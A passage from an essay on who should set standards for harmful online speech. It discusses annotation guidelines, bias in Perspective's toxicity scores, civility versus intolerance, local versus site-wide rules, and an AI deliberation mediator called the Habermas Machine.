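This is encouraging, but the conflict in the data was between two instructions, not between social groups. Applied to groups, the cautious ranking would work rather like the "any flag" rule. It would lower the rank of both the joke that mocks deaf people and a friendly use of a reclaimed slur that upsets outsiders. The method can't treat the two cases differently because the range of scores doesn't show who objects.

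*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) instead proposes giving each group influence over the model in proportion to its share of the population. That is attractive for questions such as which holidays to mention, but it fits harmful speech less well. If the chatbot split its replies in proportion to the raters in the example, it would tell the mocking joke six times in ten, and a deaf user who asked for several jokes would almost certainly see it.

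## What speaks for a single standard, and who may set it?

A rule such as "Do not mock people for a disability" would protect the deaf user from the mocking joke, no matter how many raters enjoyed it. Large social media companies already moderate by written policies like this. These policies are universal only in the sense that the same rules apply to everyone. That doesn't settle why a single set of rules is worth having or who should write it.

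### What uniformity is good for

People can read a written rule before they post. A user who wants to joke about Jesus can check whether the site allows mockery of religion. If a jury of predicted readers decided instead, the user would have to guess how strangers would react, and a cautious person might say nothing. But publishing the rule also helps people who want to evade it. Behrensen (2023), in *Improving AI-mediated Hate Speech Detection*, mentions that the German far right calls refugees "gold nuggets", a phrase that no list of banned insults is likely to contain.

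A rule also makes it easier to treat similar cases the same way. Suppose 40% of raters would flag a certain insult, and two users post it word for word. If a separate panel of five votes on each copy, the panels will reach different verdicts about 43% of the time, so one user will lose a comment that the other keeps.

Researchers and regulators want a common standard so that they can compare results. Hartmann and colleagues describe how Perspective became a shared reference point that made studies comparable, which encouraged more researchers to use it. They add that laws such as the European Union's Digital Services Act and Britain's Online Safety Act impose duties that make sense only if somebody can measure harmful content. But a shared tool can still apply different standards to different languages. In one test they cite, Perspective scored an abusive Hindi word 0.10 and the same insult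 in English 0.97. They would replace Perspective with several instruments under shared governance, each measuring one clearly defined kind of speech.

Finally, a rule limits what any one group can demand. If a site removed whatever its most offended group objected to, believers could get rid of every joke about their faith, and nationalists every joke about the army. A rule against attacking people for their religion protects believers, but they have to show that a joke attacks them, not just that it upsets them.

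### Can rules against offence create more of it?

Simpson has another reason not to let offence decide. He distinguishes raw offence, an immediate feeling of aversion, from processed offence, which lasts because the person has thought about what happened and judged it intolerable. A woman who unexpectedly sees a man's genitals may feel much the same shock whether he is a flasher or an athlete whose clothing has slipped, but she is far more likely to be seriously troubled afterwards if he is a flasher.

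Whether raw offence fades or hardens depends partly on social norms about which feelings deserve attention, and Simpson thinks the law helps to set those norms. A law that restricts conduct because it causes offence signals that feelings of offence are important, which nudges people to dwell on feelings they might otherwise have let go. Feinberg's offence principle could therefore produce more of the distress it is meant to prevent, even if nobody exaggerates on purpose. Simpson argues that laws against noise don't have this problem, because a piercing noise is unpleasant in nearly every culture, while ideas of what is offensive vary much more.

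He admits this is partly an empirical bet but offers no data. He also concedes a law might deter more offence than it encourages. Although he writes about law, the argument may fit websites better, because reporting a comment takes one click, while Faruqi's court case took almost four years. A site that acts on the number of complaints also rewards people who stir them up. During the dispute over the Danish cartoons of Muhammad, a few people sent Muslim groups a dossier that mixed the published drawings with more extreme images the newspaper had never printed.

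People who face repeated abuse have a good reply to the advice to grow a thicker skin. Someone who hears "go home" once may be able to ignore it, but this is poor advice for someone who hears it every day. Abuse that frequent can drive people out of a job or a public discussion, so it harms them as well as offending them. The advice also makes the people under attack responsible for keeping the peace. Besides, some sensitivities ought to grow. Once women had a name for sexual harassment, they could take seriously what they had been told to put up with.

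Simpson accepts most of this. He counts harassment, threats and vilification as harms, says that his argument does not affect the case for hate speech laws, and thinks it is good if harassment laws strengthen victims' sense of grievance. He objects only where people deeply disagree about whether the conduct is wrong at all, as with religious satire. So his argument works best against a standard like "Do not post what offends people", and a site can avoid the problem by naming the conduct it forbids. Simpson suggests that hate speech laws that mention offence, such as Australia's section 18C, might need minor changes for the same reason.

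Repeated abuse also complicates treating like cases alike. The first "go home" and the hundredth are the same text, so a rule applied to one comment at a time gives them the same label. A rule against harassment has to cover patterns of behaviour, and raters who see only single comments can't apply it.

### Applying a rule or giving an opinion

If a site has a rule, its raters need to apply it rather than report their own reactions. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes these two tasks. In descriptive labelling, raters give their own views, so the dataset works like a detailed opinion survey. In prescriptive labelling, they put their views aside and apply written guidelines, so that a classifier can learn to apply the same guidelines. Röttger and colleagues don't consider either method better in general, but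 they object to projects that choose neither, because the labels then represent neither a range of opinion nor a consistent rule.

To show the difference, they divided 60 raters at random into three groups of 20. Every rater judged the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not, but each group had different instructions:

| Question and instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
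| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?", with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| The same question, with only a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

(Fleiss' kappa is another measure of agreement, on the same scale as alpha.)

Raters agreed much more when they had the detailed guidelines, but the short definition made no difference. Raters who had only the definition disagreed about much the same posts as those who gave their personal opinions, presumably because they fell back on those opinions. This is a problem for the many datasets whose raters had little more than a sentence or two of guidance. The figures also imply that the rarer answer, almost certainly "hateful", made up about 21% of the first group's answers and 17% of the second's. So the guidelines barely changed how often people flagged posts, and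 mainly led them to flag the same ones.

High agreement shows that raters can follow a rule, but the rule may still be a bad one. If guidelines counted only posts containing a slur as hateful, raters would probably agree very closely and miss every coded insult.

Disagreement also means different things under the two methods. Suppose three raters in ten flag "You speak so well!", addressed to a deaf person. In a descriptive project, the flags may be real opinions or careless clicks. In a prescriptive project, the disagreement means that somebody misapplied the guidelines or that the guidelines are unclear. If the guidelines don't cover backhanded compliments, the team can add a sentence about them, and all ten raters should then give the same answer.

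Whoever writes that sentence decides a moral question for everybody. Röttger and colleagues see an advantage in guidelines, because people can read and dispute them, which they can't do with an unexplained majority vote. But they warn that the process of writing guidelines may disregard minority views if marginalised people take no part in it. The advantage also depends on publication, because users can't predict or challenge a secret rule, even if it is consistent. Röttger and colleagues note that a 300-page set of guidelines for Facebook's moderators reached outsiders in 2021 through a whistleblower.

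*Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) proposes that raters also record which guideline they applied to each text, since most projects lose this information. If two raters disagree about a friendly use of a slur, the record might show that one applied the ban on slurs and the other an exception for reclaimed ones. The team would then know which two guidelines to reconcile.

None of this helps when all the raters agree. If the guidelines leave out a coded expression and no rater knows it, nothing will prompt the team to look again. A project can guard against this by asking people from the groups concerned for their own opinions on a sample of comments and comparing those with the official labels. The project can use these descriptive answers to test its guidelines while still labeling by them.

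### One tool on many sites

Most of the advantages of a single standard come from having one within each site. Users of a chess forum need to know that forum's rules, and gain little if a newspaper follows the same ones. Rieder and Skop worry about the effects of the same standard spreading everywhere.

Their best example is The New York Times, which gave Jigsaw about 16 million moderated comments, along with its moderators' reasons for rejecting some of them. Jigsaw used these to build more Perspective scores, including one that estimates how likely the newspaper's moderators are to reject a comment. Other news outlets then used that score to find good comments for their own pages. The labels reflected one newspaper's taste, with categories such as "incoherent" and "unsubstantial", and they were rough even by its own standards. Bassey Etim, a former community editor there, told the researchers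 that most rejected comments carried a single tag, "inflammatory", and that the team would have used more specific tags if it had known how they would be used.

Small publishers are most exposed to this, because they can't afford to build a classifier. Rieder and Skop call the sameness that might result "normative homogenization", but they don't measure whether it happened. They also acknowledge forces working against it. A site could choose which of Perspective's scores to use, at what threshold, and whether to delete a comment or just warn its writer, so sites that shared a definition of toxicity could still treat the same comment differently.

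They suggest that industry alliances, publicly funded bodies or civil society groups could offer competing models, so that sites could choose among definitions too. Language models that follow a customer's policy seem to provide this choice already. But Hartmann and colleagues point out that such models let whoever writes the prompt set the definition, and that person may keep no record of changes to it. If a thousand sites write their own policies against "demeaning" remarks but all use the same model to apply them, the model's interpretation of "demeaning" could still become the common standard.

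### Rules against rudeness

Uniform rules can also be consistently unfair, as many people have said about rules of civility. Perspective's definition of toxicity begins with rude and disrespectful comments. Oh and Downey (2024), in *Does Algorithmic Content Moderation Promote Democratic Discourse?*, object that the powerful have usually decided what counts as good manners, and have used bad manners as an excuse to ignore people with a grievance. People who are treated unjustly have good reason to be angry, and they often express that anger rudely.

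Oh and Downey distinguish incivility, which is a matter of style, from intolerance, which is a refusal to treat other people as political equals. "This law is fucking barbaric" is uncivil but not intolerant, whereas a courteous essay arguing that immigrants shouldn't take part in politics is intolerant. They want moderation to target intolerance and leave incivility alone.

One study tested Perspective on more than 1.8 million tweets from Ireland's abortion debate in 2018 and more than 6 million from the American debate in 2020. In both countries, its scores correlated more strongly with incivility than with intolerance, and tweets by women and by supporters of abortion rights received higher scores. It also missed many misogynistic, homophobic and transphobic tweets that used humour or academic language instead of slurs.

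This is good evidence that a rudeness detector puts more pressure on one side of a debate than the other. It is weaker evidence about how much intolerance Perspective missed, because the researchers classified tweets with word lists, which are also bad at recognising polite contempt. They also used software to guess the writers' gender. The harm depends on what a site does with a higher score, which doesn't by itself delete a tweet.

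Rieder and Skop note that civility can also protect marginalised people by guaranteeing them a share of respect, and someone who receives forty furious messages may leave whether or not the anger is justified. A site that exempted only justified anger would also have to judge whose cause is just, including that of angry opponents of abortion.

Oh and Downey's alternative is still a single standard, but it would forbid intolerance rather than swearing. Moderators can apply a ban on swear words evenly with hardly any training, but they need judgment to recognise intolerance, and people disagree about it more. A site could reasonably accept less consistent decisions in exchange for a rule aimed at the more serious wrong. It could reduce the inconsistency by banning personal insults while leaving people free to swear about laws, politicians' decisions or the weather.

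### Better tools in the wrong hands

All of these proposals assume that better detection is desirable, but Behrensen argues that it creates a moral dilemma. Sites need software to find hate speech, and that software ought to become less biased and better at understanding context and coded language. But such software could also help governments in Iran, China or Russia find dissidents' coded messages. Company owners can misuse it too. Behrensen's example is Elon Musk, who bought Twitter as a self-described champion of free speech and then suspended an account that tracked his private plane. So there are also good reasons to leave detection flawed, because the flaws help dissenters avoid being detected.

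The danger has probably grown since Behrensen wrote in 2023. A censor once needed thousands of labelled examples to train a classifier, but can now give a language model a new policy instead. Knowledge of particular codes transfers less easily, since learning what brackets around a surname mean doesn't teach a model the slang of Iranian protesters.

Still, leaving the tools flawed seems a mistake. Determined governments can pay for their own, so the people reliably harmed would be those targeted by coded abuse and those whose friendly slurs the tools mistake for abuse. Behrensen's argument is more persuasive as a reason to worry about who controls the standard. A tool that follows any policy is only as good as that policy, and users need to see the rules and be able to appeal decisions to discover that a site has begun to treat criticism of its owner as harassment.

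### A standard that people have reason to accept

Everyone *shares* a standard if each person would reach it on their own. The surveys suggest that few standards for harmful speech meet this test, apart from those against the very worst content. It is more realistic to aim for a standard that everyone *has reason to accept*. An atheist who sees nothing wrong with calling believers idiots may still accept a rule against insulting people for their views on religion, because it also protects atheists. The rule does not wrong the atheist, who was outvoted and still thinks the comment is harmless.

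A majority vote on the rules gives the outvoted side some reason to accept them, since everyone had an equal say. In *Democracy in America* (1835), Alexis de Tocqueville warned that an unchecked majority can be as tyrannical as a king. Mill added in *On Liberty* (1859) that public opinion can oppress people even without the law. The usual remedy is to exclude some matters from the vote. Users could vote on whether to allow swearing or blasphemy, for example, but not on whether to allow threats against Muslims or to stop Black users from describing racism.

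Without such limits, a vote might well leave minorities with little protection. *Toxic speech and limited demand for content moderation on social media* reports two experiments in which 5,130 and 3,734 participants saw examples of incivility, intolerance and violent threats. Demand for moderation depended on how severe the speech was and whom it attacked, but it was limited overall. Rights don't settle the question either, because somebody has to list and interpret them, and a right to free expression also protects the writer of an intolerant comment.

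Letting each community set its own rules reduces the number of people living under rules they oppose. Suppose that 600 of a site's 1,000 users want to ban swearing. A single vote leaves 400 people outvoted. If the site consists of two forums of 500, one with 450 supporters of the ban and the other with 150, separate votes leave only 200 outvoted. Local rules also fit Rieder and Skop's hope for many public spaces with different rules. They work less well for people who have nowhere else to go, such as a deaf reader of the only local newspaper. A forum could also vote to welcome racists, and threats spread beyond the forum where somebody posts them. A sensible compromise is a short list of rules for the whole site, with everything else left to the forums.

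The people a rule is meant to protect could help write it. Hartmann and colleagues want developers to define toxicity with affected communities in an open process. In their view, a definition can be legitimate without consensus, as long as its makers record systematic disagreements instead of averaging them away.

Drafting guidelines uses minority knowledge much more efficiently than voting on comments does. A Jewish rater who is repeatedly outvoted on bracketed surnames could explain the code once to the people writing the guidelines. The other drafters can question the explanation, so nobody needs a veto. But the method depends on who is invited, and organisers may not know at first which groups to ask. The Kenyan fact-checkers showed this when they had the list of target groups changed.

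### Deliberation with a machine mediator

Deliberation goes further, because participants hear each other's reasons and may change their minds. It is slow and expensive, so Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, built a language-model mediator that could make it cheaper. They named it the Habermas Machine, after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who thought that rational people would reach agreement if they could deliberate under ideal conditions. Over 5,700 people in the UK took part, mostly in groups of about five. A round went as follows:

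1. Each person privately wrote a short opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. One model drafted many possible group statements. Another predicted how each person would rank them, and a simulated election picked the best.
3. The participants ranked the leading statements, then wrote critiques of the winner.
4. The system used the critiques to draft new statements, and the participants ranked those.

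Participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and preferred the revised statements to the first ones about two-thirds of the time.

To find out whether the minority had been heard, the researchers placed every opinion and statement on a scale from disagreement to agreement. They then modelled a statement's position $s$ as a mixture of the majority's average position $M$ and the minority's average position $m$:

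$$s = (1-w)\,M + w\,m.$$

The minority made up 29% of a group on average, and its weight $w$ in the first statements was also 0.29. After the critiques, the weight rose to 0.36. If the majority stands at 1 and the minority at −1, that moves the statement from 0.42 to 0.28, which still leans clearly towards the majority. The weight probably rose because the first statements favoured the majority, so the minority had more to criticise.

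The minority gained influence over the text but lost some of its members. The majority grew in 29% to 32% of the rounds that began with disagreement, and the minority grew in 20% to 26%. The shift towards the majority could mean that it had better arguments, or that people feel pressure to agree. The researchers found no sign that groups moved simply because they had seen more statements favouring the majority.

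The scale measures only which side a statement leans towards, so a statement could get a high minority weight and still omit the minority's best reason. Independent judges saw no significant difference between the machine's and the human mediators' statements in whether they included the minority's view. "Minority" here means whoever was outnumbered on a question, not a marginalised group. The researchers also screened out questions likely to provoke offensive comments, which would probably exclude a debate about who may use which slur. They warn that the system may produce harmful statements if participants' opinions are harmful, so a site would still need some rules that deliberation can't overturn.

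In a follow-up, *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) point out that designers could change the rule for the simulated election to amplify minority voices. An earlier version of the system tested several rules, including one based only on the most dissatisfied participant. That flexibility is useful, but it means the mediator's designers, too, have to decide how much a minority should count.

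*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises several more basic criticisms. Volpe argues that Habermas never wanted discussions to be organised around producing consensus, and that optimising for consensus may undermine people's freedom to reason together. Palomo Hernández adds that the training data and the voting rule already contain a view of what deliberation is for. *Computation and Deliberation*, a reply in Communications of the ACM, argues that AI should support the human relationships that deliberation builds. Participants in the experiments never spoke to each other, so they had little chance to build such relationships. Trust may also be a problem. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) reports that some groups are much less willing than others to accept an AI mediator. People are unlikely to feel bound by a process they refused to join.

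The objection about consensus is less serious if the aim is a rule that people have reason to accept. Tessler and colleagues suggest that people may endorse a group statement they don't fully agree with if the process was fair. Their survey partly supports this. Participants reported no change in their views in 60% of rounds, yet in two-thirds of rounds they chose the final group statement over their own original opinion as the best expression of their current view.

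But each group discussed three different questions, so a person outnumbered on the voting age could be in the majority on the next topic, which makes losing easier to accept. Deaf users would be outnumbered every time a site discussed a rule about deaf people, so they might reasonably want more than a fair hearing before accepting the result.
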